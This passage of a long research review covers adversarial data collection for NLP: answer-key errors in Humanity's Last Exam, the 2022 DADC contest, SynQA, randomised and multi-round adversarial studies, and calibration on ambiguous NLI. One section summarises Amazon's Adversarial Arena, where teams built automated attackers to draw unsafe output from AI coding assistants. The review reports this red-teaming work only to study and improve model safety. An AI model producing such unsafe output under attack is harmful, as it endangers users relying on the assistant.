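Human checking helps, but it has to improve as the model does. If checkers catch 40 of the 50 wrong keys and reject no good questions, the share of apparent errors that come from wrong keys falls to about 10% for the model with 90% accuracy. It is still 34% for the model with 98% accuracy.

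The example assumes that the model never makes the same mistake as the question writer, which is too pessimistic where a misconception is common. It also assumes that people trying to fool a model make no more mistakes than usual, which is probably too optimistic. Ambiguous questions can be mistaken for model errors in the same way as questions with wrong answer keys. Adversarial NLI fits the pattern, since human checkers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent errors in the second round, when the model was stronger, than in the first.

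### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented recent case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that developers widely use to test leading models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors submitted questions with answers, and software put each question to several models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question went on to human review only if no model gave the contributor's answer. A multiple-choice question could still go on if only one model gave that answer, since that model might have guessed. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

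The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this screen. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and nearly all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000. Human review should then have removed many of them, although the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution because the questions were so specialised. They expected reviewers only to judge whether a question followed the guidelines. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

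In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

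The exam's makers defend their method and give lower figures. Before the release, they had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and revised the exam after each round. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way for a sample of 200. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question.

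They argue that one reviewer is not enough, because a reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and that others had missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which reviewers can't look up, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are fair objections to treating every conflict with the literature as an error. But outsiders can't find the mistakes in answers they can't look up, and the same article describes the solutions as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". The makers also gave the original authors a say in whether a flagged answer was wrong.

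The largest check so far, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole exam. The team had outside experts judge each question, compared the official answers with repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to its own experts. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. In some of the revised questions, only the explanation needed repair. When the answer was at fault, it was usually incorrect rather than vague or incomplete.

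One question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft should be accepted if both models are the same. The official answer was originally less than 1, because hardware can introduce tiny differences between the two runs. The revised answer is exactly 1, which follows from the mathematics. An engineer could defend the original answer, but a model that gave the textbook answer of 1 would have been marked wrong, making the question more likely to be included in the exam.

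Models gained about 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for instance, rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on these questions, but scored only 43.3% on the whole corrected exam. The six other models with published scores also did better on the repaired questions than on the exam overall. One possible reason is that many of the faulty questions were fairly easy and had passed the screen only because of their errors. Another is that Zhai and colleagues used models to help find faults and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give.

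The physics audit has a similar weakness. Of the exam's physics questions, Ansari and colleagues examined only those that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong on every attempt, and they found that most of the apparent errors came from faults in the questions or their answers. The model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained. If it had scored zero on the 86 omitted questions, omitting them would by itself have raised its score to 82%.

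Removing a faulty question is reasonable, but looking for faults only where the model failed can only raise its score. A model can also give the same wrong answer as the answer key, especially since the exam's questions and answers are public and may be in its training data. The physicists would have had to check a sample of the answers that were marked correct to find such cases.

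## What ten thousand training examples are worth

In Track 2 of the 2022 contest, each team submitted 10,000 training examples for the same model. The winning set was the one that best trained the model to answer the questions from Track 1. Most machine-learning contests instead give every team the same data and reward the best model.

New datasets often appear together with a larger model or a new training method, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Track 2 ruled out both as explanations. But the DADC Workshop planned to train every model with default settings, and a set of hard questions might need longer training than the defaults allow, which would make it look less useful than it is.

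Additional adversarial questions also stop helping much at around ten thousand. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, the 2021 paper that introduced the SynQA model, measured how RoBERTa improved as its training set of human-written adversarial questions grew. The gains levelled off at about 5,000 to 6,000 questions, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added only 0.5 F1. A team could therefore have replaced a few thousand adversarial questions with other training examples with little loss in F1.

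### Selecting, writing or generating

The rules didn't require training questions to be new or to fool a model. Few teams could have written 10,000 new questions that fooled a strong one. In 2021, crowdworkers trying to fool a SynQA model took 81 minutes per confirmed success, so 10,000 would have taken about 13,500 hours.

AdversarialQA has 30,000 training questions, 10,000 for each of its three adversary models, and SQuAD has about 87,600. The simplest entry would have been one of the three AdversarialQA sets, but the best choice depends on the test. Bartolo advised Kovatchev to check progress on a mix of SQuAD and AdversarialQA questions but didn't say how much weight to give each.

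The weights matter. In *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa scored 1.1 points higher on the hardest questions after training on the set written against RoBERTa than after training on the BiDAF set, but 7.9 points lower on ordinary questions. If h is the share of the hardest questions in a test, the RoBERTa set is the better choice only when

1.1 × h > 7.9 × (1 − h), or h > 0.88

A team would have done better with training questions written against the weakest model, unless nearly nine in ten test questions were of the hardest kind.

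No Track 2 scores or descriptions of entries seem to be public, so the evidence on what makes good training data comes from experiments outside the contest.

### How SynQA's makers generated questions

The SynQA model came from an attempt to turn a small set of adversarial questions into a large one. Its makers built a four-stage pipeline that began by selecting passages from SQuAD's training set.

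In the second stage, software picks out stretches of text that someone might ask about. This is harder than it sounds. People had chosen 13 different answers per passage on average, and in 90% of passages some of these overlapped, as "Denver Broncos" overlaps with a longer phrase about whom the Broncos defeated. A program that looks for names found only 30% of the answers people had chosen. The team trained a model to score every possible span instead:

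probability that the span from word i to word j is an answer = σ(sᵢ · eⱼ / √d)

Here sᵢ is a list of d numbers that represents word i as a possible first word, eⱼ represents word j as a possible last word, and σ turns the result into a probability. This method found 44% of the answers people had chosen.

The language model BART then generates a question for each answer, in a style that depends on its training data. One passage says that Derek Jacobi reintroduced the Master, a *Doctor Who* villain, in the 2007 episode "Utopia", and that John Simm took over the role during the same story. BART generated a question about who portrayed the Master in that episode when trained on SQuAD questions, and "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?" when trained on AdversarialQA. The second question requires a comparison and is clearer, since both actors played the part in that story.

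Harder questions were more often invalid. The team checked 30 questions from each version of BART and judged 90% valid after training on SQuAD and 77% after training on AdversarialQA. Training on both gave 93%, so the team used the combination.

The last stage dealt with the faulty questions. Six question-answering models, which differed only in their random seeds, answered each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the team kept the question unchanged. If fewer did but at least two agreed with each other, their answer replaced the intended one. The team discarded the rest.

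Replacing answers worked better than strict filtering. When RoBERTa trained only on unfiltered synthetic questions, it scored 32.8 F1 on the AdversarialQA questions written against RoBERTa. Keeping only the questions that all six models answered as intended raised this to 40.3, and replacing answers raised it to 44.6. Strict filtering probably removes many of the difficult questions, which are the reason for generating adversarial data. Replacement risks turning a mistake that several models share into the official answer.

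The team also dropped answers that the second stage had rated unlikely, which raised the score to 45.9 and left 380,785 questions.

### What the synthetic questions added

The team trained the final model, a RoBERTa, first on the synthetic questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. They compared it with three alternatives on AdversarialQA and in a live test that randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of the four models. The last column gives the workers' average confirmed success rate.

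| Training data for RoBERTa | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | Questions that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 380,785 synthetic questions (SynQA) | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more on other Wikipedia passages | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The paper's two headline results appear to come from different models. The 3.7 F1 gain on AdversarialQA matches the average for the model in the last row, while the model that people fooled only 8.8% of the time gained 3.5 F1.

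The two columns also differ on which data helped more. Adding AdversarialQA doubled the F1 score but made the model only slightly harder to fool. Adding synthetic questions raised F1 by about five points but halved the workers' success rate. One likely reason is that AdversarialQA's training and test questions came from the same project, so a model can learn its patterns, while live writers can try something new. Chance may also have contributed, because only 30 to 40 people of varying skill wrote questions for each model. The halving is the more secure of the two results. Across all questions, the rate fell from 15.5% to 6.7%, even though workers facing SynQA spent longer on each question.

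SynQA also did better than the model without synthetic data on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. Its F1 score averaged about 1.8 points higher across all twelve, and was about four points higher on SQuAD, on DROP and on SearchQA, which uses quiz questions and web search results.

This success doesn't carry over easily to Track 2, because SynQA trained on about 500,000 questions and the track's limit was 10,000. Synthetic questions are easy to produce, but each one improves a model less. After training on 87,598 unfiltered synthetic questions, RoBERTa scored at most 33.3 F1 on the questions written to fool it. In *Beat the AI*, it had scored 41.0 after training on 10,000 human-written questions. In Track 2, a generator would have been useful mainly for producing a large pool from which to choose the best questions.

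### A randomised comparison

Different people wrote AdversarialQA and SQuAD, years apart and for different pay, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of writing questions against a model. To measure that effect, Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model. All three worked from the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, with five questions per passage and the same basic pay. Workers earned an extra $0.15 for each question that fooled a model. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

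The researchers then built training sets of equal size. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, for example, one set included those three. A second set included any three of the five, and a third included three questions on the same passage from the group with no model. Each set had 11,330 training questions, and the equivalent sets for ELECTRA had about 14,600.

The next table shows RoBERTa's scores after training on the BERT sets, with and without 23,100 of the older questions. Those older questions were based on Google searches and had been used to train the adversaries. The scores are averages over AdversarialQA's three parts and over the twelve MRQA datasets.

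| Training data for RoBERTa | AdversarialQA, F1 | MRQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 36.8 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial questions, successful or not | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Only adversarial questions that fooled BERT | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Older questions alone | 37.5 | 59.1 |
| Older plus ordinary | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Older plus adversarial, successful or not | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Older plus only those that fooled BERT | 50.0 | 55.8 |

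On AdversarialQA, training on questions written to fool BERT raised scores by about nine points, and it made almost no difference whether the questions had succeeded. But on the broader MRQA tests, training on a mixture of successful and failed attempts lowered scores by about two points compared with ordinary questions, and training on only the successes lowered them by nearly five more. Adding the successes to the older questions even made RoBERTa worse on MRQA than training on the older questions alone.

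Collectors of adversarial data usually keep only the questions that the model answered incorrectly. AdversarialQA, for instance, contains only such questions, so a Track 2 team that selected from it could not include any that the model had answered correctly.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of the damage, because they tend to be more common among questions that fooled BERT, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. The questions that fooled BERT also covered a narrower range of content. In the development set of ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 among the same number of questions that had fooled BERT. This is probably because BERT was good at dates and names and writers learned to avoid them.

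DROP was one exception to the general pattern. RoBERTa scored 51.2 F1 on it after training on the mixture of successful and failed attempts, compared with 38.9 after training on ordinary questions. But DROP was also collected with a model in the loop, so it is closer to AdversarialQA than the other eleven datasets are.

The most important exception for Track 2 is ELECTRA, the model the organisers planned to train. Questions written against ELECTRA prepared it no better for AdversarialQA than ordinary questions did. Questions written against BERT helped a little if the set included failed attempts to fool it, but the advantage largely disappeared once the older questions were added to the training data. ELECTRA's results also varied widely between runs. After training on the questions that fooled BERT, its scores on the BiDAF part of AdversarialQA had a standard deviation of 11 points across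 ten runs. With that much variation, Track 2 would have needed its five runs per team.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of questions against fixed models. Supporters of the method could reply that its benefits come from repetition, because writers must find something new each time the model improves. Eric Wallace, who had led the Quizbowl study, tested this with a second team. They ran twenty rounds of collection in about twenty days for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021).

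To make this affordable, the team used only ten paragraphs from old books, including a life of Michael Faraday and an account of yellow fever experiments. The task was a two-label form of NLI, in which the model decides whether a statement definitely follows from the paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote 550 statements per round under each of three conditions: with no model, with a model that never changed, and with a model that the team retrained after every round. Other workers labelled the statements without seeing the writer's label, and the team kept those with strong agreement, about 7,000 for each condition.

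By the last round, the statements could be quite different depending on whether the worker faced a model. A worker with no model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. Another, facing the retrained model, wrote a statement that required some counting: Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts.

For the test, three members of the team and five outside researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs, without using a model. Ordinary data gave the best results in the first four rounds, but its results then levelled off while the adversarial data kept helping. After twenty rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained adversary was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on data from the unchanged adversary scored in between. People scored 93.2%.

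The adversarial statements were longer and more varied, and their labels were harder to guess without the paragraphs. A model that saw only the statements guessed 75.4% of the labels correctly in the ordinary set, but 69.7% in the set from the retrained adversary. But the adversarial statements took workers longer to produce and cost about twice as much each. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because after the early rounds no amount of ordinary data in the study matched them.

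Some of the test's writers expected adversarial data to do best, and they may have favoured its kind of difficulty. A second test, which pooled held-out statements from all three conditions, gave the same ranking, but two-thirds of that pool came from people trying to fool a model. The advantage was also smaller for ALBERT, a model that nobody had tried to fool. It scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the data from the retrained adversary, which is about 16% fewer errors.

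### Why the results differ

The randomised study, which seems to count against adversarial data, and the twenty-round study, which seems to support it, agree more closely once their tests are taken into account. In the twenty-round study, Wallace and colleagues tested models on new statements about paragraphs already used in training. When they tried the same models on MNLI and HANS, two NLI tests with other texts, all three kinds of training data gave similar results, and none clearly improved on the starting model. So neither study found that adversarial data generally helps with unfamiliar kinds of material.

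Wallace and colleagues collected roughly 700 statements about each paragraph, while the BERT sets in the randomised study had about three questions per passage. When ordinary writers produce hundreds of statements about one paragraph, they run out of obvious things to say and start to repeat themselves, so a model that gets them to write something new is more useful. With three questions per passage, there is little repetition to prevent. Track 2 was closer to the second case, because its rules kept the test passages out of the training data.

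The effect of the repeated rounds themselves is less clear. Data from the unchanged adversary also beat ordinary data, so part of the benefit came from using an adversary at all and collecting enough data. Retraining the adversary added a statistically significant gain, but only this study has measured it, on ten paragraphs.

Ordinary data also contributed to the good results. SynQA was trained on all of SQuAD as well as on adversarial questions, and Wallace and colleagues started from a model already trained on three large NLI datasets. ELECTRA would have started Track 2 with no training in question answering, so any ordinary questions needed to train it had to be among the team's 10,000.

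All this suggests mixing perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 adversarial questions, the point where the gains level off, with ordinary ones for the rest of the entry. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a mixture under Track 2's conditions. A team that only wanted to win might still have used more adversarial questions, since the track's test consisted of them.

### Choosing examples by difficulty

A later contest set almost the same problem for questions about images. Elachqar (2025), in *DCVLR Competition Results*, reports that 59 teams registered to assemble training sets of about 10,000 examples, which the contest judged on ten tests of reasoning. One team afterwards published the kind of analysis that Track 2 lacks. Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, measured the difficulty of each example by having the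 model try it 16 times before training. They then trained copies of the model on sets of 1,000 examples:

| How often the untrained model was right | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| At least 15 times out of 16 | 44.0% |
| At most 8 times | 49.1% |
| At most 3 times | 47.2% |
| Random selection | 47.5% |

Training on easy examples helped the model least, but training on the hardest ones worked no better than training on a random selection. More data didn't help either, with accuracy at 47.5% for 1,000 random examples and 46.7% for 10,000.

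The choice of source mattered more than the choice of examples within it. The team's contest entry, also of 1,000 examples, had raised the model's score from 38.4% to 46.0%. One of the ten tests, a set of questions about academic papers, supplied almost half of the test items, and the entry's examples came mainly from a dataset that resembled that test. Accuracy on it rose by 17.7 percentage points, enough to account for the whole improvement. Combined accuracy on the other nine tests fell slightly. The entry also scored a little below the average for random selections the team later drew from the same source. In Track 2, similarly, a team might have gained more from guessing what the test would look like than from any clever selection method.

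The case for hard examples is stronger in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and learns from which of its attempts succeed. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained three models on a tenth of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points, and training on the easiest tenth raised it by 3 to 15. Their method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. The model soon gets easy problems right on every attempt, while hard ones keep producing a mixture of right and wrong answers.

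The title overstates the result, though. Training on a random tenth of the problems raised accuracy by 29 to 36 points, so choosing the hardest problems added only one to five points. Pikus and colleagues also report better results on a much harder maths competition, where the model trained on hard problems scored 40% and the original 33%, a difference of one problem out of 15.

The same idea can steer a program that writes its own questions. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, had one language model play two roles. As the challenger it reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and as the solver it tries to answer without the document. The solver makes eight attempts, and the challenger's reward depends on how mixed the results are:

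reward = exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of correct attempts. The reward is the full 1 when four out of eight attempts are correct, 0.82 when two are, and 0.37 when one is. It is 0.04 when the solver always or never gets the question right.

A wrong answer key would look like a success under the 2022 contest's rule, but it earns the challenger almost nothing here because the solver's answers will rarely match it. However, the challenger gets the full reward for an ambiguous question if it has two good answers and the solver gives each half the time.

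The four small models that Liu and colleagues trained this way gained 5.7 to 11.9 percentage points in average score on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Versions in which the model invented questions without documents improved less. SynQA also relied on real passages, but it needed 30,000 human-written adversarial questions to learn from, whereas SPICE needed none.

### Training data from competing teams

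Amazon has tried a more direct successor to the 2022 contest, with automated systems instead of human writers. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition among ten university teams on the safety of AI coding assistants. Five teams built programs to draw unsafe responses from an assistant, and the other five tried to make their assistants safe without making them less useful. The competition's four tournaments, between which teams could improve their systems, produced 19,683 labelled conversations.

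Fine-tuning a small open model on the conversations in which the assistant had behaved safely made it noticeably safer on two outside tests. The tests compared the model with itself before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether an equal number of conversations from another source would have worked as well. The competition had no randomised control group, which Kaushik and colleagues needed to answer that question for human writers.

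The scoring in Amazon's competition addressed a weakness of Track 1, where a team could use one reliable trick on passage after passage. An attacking team's score was its success rate multiplied by a measure of how varied its successful conversations were. Conversations from different teams also differed more from one another than those from a single team did, which supports having several teams collect data independently.

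The competition covered more than one kind of unsafe behaviour, but most teams found one kind easier to trigger and concentrated on it in the later rounds, much as the crowdworkers facing BERT had stopped asking about dates. Goyal and colleagues suggest scoring each kind separately and combining the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low.

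## Overconfidence after training on adversarial data

Training data affects a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. A model assigns a probability to each answer, and people who rely on the model may check only the low-probability answers. Li and Michael (2022) examined whether training on adversarial data makes these probabilities less reliable. Their paper, *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, was the subject of the workshop's best-paper talk.

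Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers but gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Li and Michael studied calibration in natural language inference (NLI), where careful readers often disagree about the right label.

### How selection changes the share of ambiguous examples

In one sentence pair from SNLI, an NLI dataset based on image captions, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. The second is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Of the 100 people who judged the pair, 50 said the second sentence follows from the first and 50 chose neutral.

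Suppose a writer labels this pair "follows" and the model labels it "neutral". The writer has apparently fooled the model, although half of all readers would agree with the model's label. Selecting examples where the writer and model disagree may therefore over-sample such pairs, just as it collects wrong answer keys.

Checking training examples can make a model overconfident by removing ambiguous ones. Given "Ana told Maria that she had won," readers who think "she" means Ana will say that "Ana had won" follows, and the rest will choose neutral. A project that keeps only pairs on which its checkers agree will drop many pairs like this one, so a model trained on what remains will see few cases where it should be uncertain.

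An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Of 1,000 pairs, 900 are clear and 100 are ambiguous, with readers split evenly between two labels. The model disagrees with the writer on 5% of the clear pairs and half of the ambiguous ones. Checkers always agree with the writer on clear pairs.

| Pairs kept | Ambiguous | Clear | Ambiguous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 900 | 10% |
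| The model disagrees with the writer | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| The model disagrees, and at least two of three checkers side with the writer | 25 | 45 | 36% |
| The model disagrees, and all five checkers side with the writer | about 2 | 45 | 3% |

A lenient check therefore leaves too many ambiguous pairs, and a strict one leaves too few.

Under-sampling ambiguous sentences should make a model overconfident about them. The effect of over-sampling them is harder to predict. A model trained on many pairs with no settled answer might learn to give low-confidence answers even on clear ones. But if a project keeps only labels that contradict the old model, the new model may learn the opposite reading with just as much confidence.

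*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) provides indirect evidence of over-sampling. Phang, Chen and colleagues used 18 models in turn to remove easy examples from SNLI and from MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. The stronger the model, the less the original annotators had agreed about the remaining examples. However, the experiment used only existing sentences, and some of the disputed examples may have had wrong labels.

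### Measuring ambiguity with a hundred labels

To tell whether a model is too sure about an ambiguous pair, researchers need to know how much people disagree about it. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Li and Michael used the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, to measure ambiguity.

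Five labels were often too few to identify the most common label, which changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs after 100 new annotators labeled each one. In one of the pairs that changed, the first sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said the second sentence follows from the first, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

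Entropy summarises how divided the labels are:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees, 1 for the parachute pair, and about 1.58 if people split equally among the three labels.

High entropy doesn't always mean that a sentence is ambiguous. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) also attributes disagreement to vague instructions and annotators' behaviour. Nie, Zhou and Bansal tried to limit carelessness by testing workers before and during the job, and about 40% of applicants failed the entrance test. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual annotators can recognise ambiguity and that ambiguity explains much of the variation in labels. Entropy is therefore a reasonable guide to ambiguity, though it doesn't show why annotators disagreed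 in a particular case.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The measure has a flaw when people disagree. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) imagined a perfect model that gives each label a probability equal to its share of human votes. For the parachute pair it would be 50% confident. Its top answer would always match the majority, so it would be scored as 100% accurate, but its average confidence on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI would be about 75%. Its calibration error would therefore be 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary RoBERTa model.

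Other measures compare the model's probabilities directly with people's votes. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the model's probability for label i. A perfect match scores 0. On the parachute pair, a model that gives 90% to one of the two popular labels and 10% to the other scores 0.51. At 99% and 1% it scores 1.61, because the measure heavily penalises a model for nearly ruling out an answer that many people chose. A model that gave each of the three labels one third would score 0.41, better than both of the others.

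Models trained on ordinary data already did badly by this measure. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, a large RoBERTa model had an average divergence of 0.87, worse than the 0.36 obtained by giving every label equal probability. On the SNLI part, the model did slightly better than equal probabilities, at 0.49 against 0.55.

### Ordinary, adversarial and mixed training

Li and Michael compared NLI models trained on ordinary data, on adversarial data and on both. The adversarial data was Adversarial NLI, and the ordinary data came from SNLI, MNLI and FEVER-NLI, a version of the FEVER fact-checking dataset. The paper omits FEVER-NLI by mistake, but Li and Michael correct this on their code page. Using FEVER-NLI makes the comparison neater, because it means the ordinary model was trained on all the ordinary data used to train the adversaries in Adversarial NLI.

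The ordinary and adversarial models did not clearly differ in accuracy. But the model trained only on adversarial data was more overconfident and less well calibrated, especially on ambiguous pairs. Training on both kinds of data removed much of this problem.

The difference in confidence matters even when accuracy is similar. Suppose two models each get 60% of a set of pairs right, one with an average confidence of 75% and the other with 90%. They would tie on an accuracy leaderboard, but someone who accepts every answer above 85% confidence would accept far more of the second model's errors.

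The flaw that Baan and colleagues identified can't explain this result. Scoring against the majority label makes a suitably cautious model look worse than it is, but here the more confident model did badly.

The finding about accuracy may not hold for less disputed examples. ChaosNLI consists of pairs that divided their original annotators, and earlier models' accuracy fell from about 90% on its clearest pairs to about 50% on its most disputed ones. Nie and colleagues, who created Adversarial NLI, found that RoBERTa scored 83.5% on the standard SNLI test after training only on their data and 92.6% after training on SNLI and MNLI. On MNLI, the scores were about 86% and 91%.

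### Other differences between the datasets

Adversarial NLI differs from ordinary datasets in several ways besides its use of an adversary, and any of them could affect a model's confidence. It has about 163,000 training examples, compared with 943,000 in SNLI and MNLI together. Its premises average 56 words, according to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), while MNLI's average 20. Most of its premises also come from different sources, and 42% of its training examples are neutral.

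The choice of test may matter most, because ChaosNLI's pairs come from SNLI and MNLI. They resemble the ordinary model's training data but are unfamiliar to a model trained only on Adversarial NLI, and models are often less well calibrated on unfamiliar data. Training on a mixture that included SNLI and MNLI helped, but that improvement would be expected whether the overconfidence came from adversarial selection or from unfamiliar test data.

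The way Nie and colleagues built their training set also casts doubt on selection as the explanation. They kept, without human checking, the examples that the model had labelled as the writer intended, which were about four-fifths of everything collected. When the model disagreed with the writer, they had people check the example and discarded it only if the checkers couldn't agree on a label. If two checkers agreed with each other but not with the writer, the example stayed in the training set with the checkers' label.

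Under these rules, the parachute pair would almost certainly have stayed in, because it has only two plausible labels and at least two of the three checkers would have to choose the same one. The filtering that could remove ambiguous pairs applied mainly to the test sets, which contain only errors that checkers had confirmed.

Keeping the failed attempts also weakens the over-sampling effect. In the invented example, a project that kept all 1,000 pairs would still have 10% ambiguous ones. Writers trying to fool a model may have produced more ambiguous sentences than usual, but the agreement figures don't show a large increase. Checkers agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time in the three rounds, about the same as 85% to 86% for SNLI and MNLI. But if those figures cover only the development and test sets, selecting confirmed examples would have raised them.

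So Li and Michael have good evidence that training only on this dataset produces an overconfident model, but weaker evidence that ambiguity is the reason. A fairer test would use datasets that differ only in whether the writers were trying to fool a model. The twenty-round study by Eric Wallace and his colleagues produced such datasets. Researchers could train models on equal amounts of data from each and collect 100 labels for each test statement. Collecting 100 labels for each pair from Adversarial NLI would also help, because those pairs would be unfamiliar to the ordinary model rather than the adversarially trained one.

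### Later evidence on confidence and disagreement

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison using newer models, but more recent studies help explain what causes overconfidence and how to reduce it.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested models trained on ordinary MNLI data. They measured calibration against the label chosen by a random person instead of the majority label, which avoids the flaw Baan and colleagues described. On ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large had a calibration error of 27.8%, and the newer DeBERTa-v3 had one of 36.0%. Models can therefore be severely overconfident on ambiguous sentences without being trained on adversarial data.

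Much of it is easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number, T, before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing which answer comes first. Tao and colleagues chose T using half of ChaosNLI and tested the result on the other half:

| How they set T for RoBERTa-Large | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| No scaling | 27.8% |
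| Using majority labels | 10.6% |
| Using all the human labels | 3.2% |
| Using one randomly chosen person's label per pair | 2.8% |

Majority labels work less well because a 51–49 split gets the same label as unanimous agreement, so the T chosen from them leaves the model too confident.

A model can have a low average calibration error and still assign the wrong confidence to individual pairs. Temperature scaling uses a single T, which lowers confidence on clear and ambiguous pairs alike, so it can't fully correct a model whose main fault is failing to tell them apart. When Baan and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa, the model's calibration error against the majority fell from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities and people's votes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer pairs had a near-perfect match. If adversarial training makes a model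 overconfident mainly on ambiguous pairs, as Li and Michael found, temperature scaling may only partly correct it.

Changing the training labels can do more. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which can write out a probability for each label. They measured how far these probabilities were from people's votes using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

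| Training | Accuracy on ChaosNLI | Distance from people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 60.3% | 0.375 |
| Rewarded for favouring the majority label | 69.9% | 0.477 |
| Rewarded for matching people's votes, with extra weight on disputed pairs | 76.8% | 0.181 |

Training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from people's views. Rewarding it for matching the votes improved both. This suggests that much of the harm from training on ambiguous examples comes from giving each one a single label. An adversarial project that produces many ambiguous sentences could still use them for training by asking more people to label them.

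Collecting 100 labels for each pair could be expensive. Nie, Zhou and Bansal paid up to about $0.50 for every ten labels, so 100 would cost up to about $5, compared with about $1 to create and check an example for Adversarial NLI. Tao and colleagues' results suggest a cheaper option for temperature scaling, since one label per pair was enough when it came from a randomly chosen person. A writer's own label can't replace the random person's if the project kept it because it contradicted the model.

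## Whether test sets written against one model are fair to others

Li and Michael studied adversarial data as training material. Sam Bowman, the next speaker on the workshop's programme, discussed its use for testing in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He used "adversarial collection" to mean building a dataset entirely from examples on which one particular system fails. He thought this promising for producing training data, studying how a model behaves and comparing the robustness of a known set of models, but called it "unfixably broken" as a way of making benchmark test sets.

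In his abstract in the Association for Computational Linguistics proceedings, Bowman argues that writing a test set against one model changes which features of language appear in it. He adds that this can also change how models rank, putting those that resemble the best current systems at a disadvantage.

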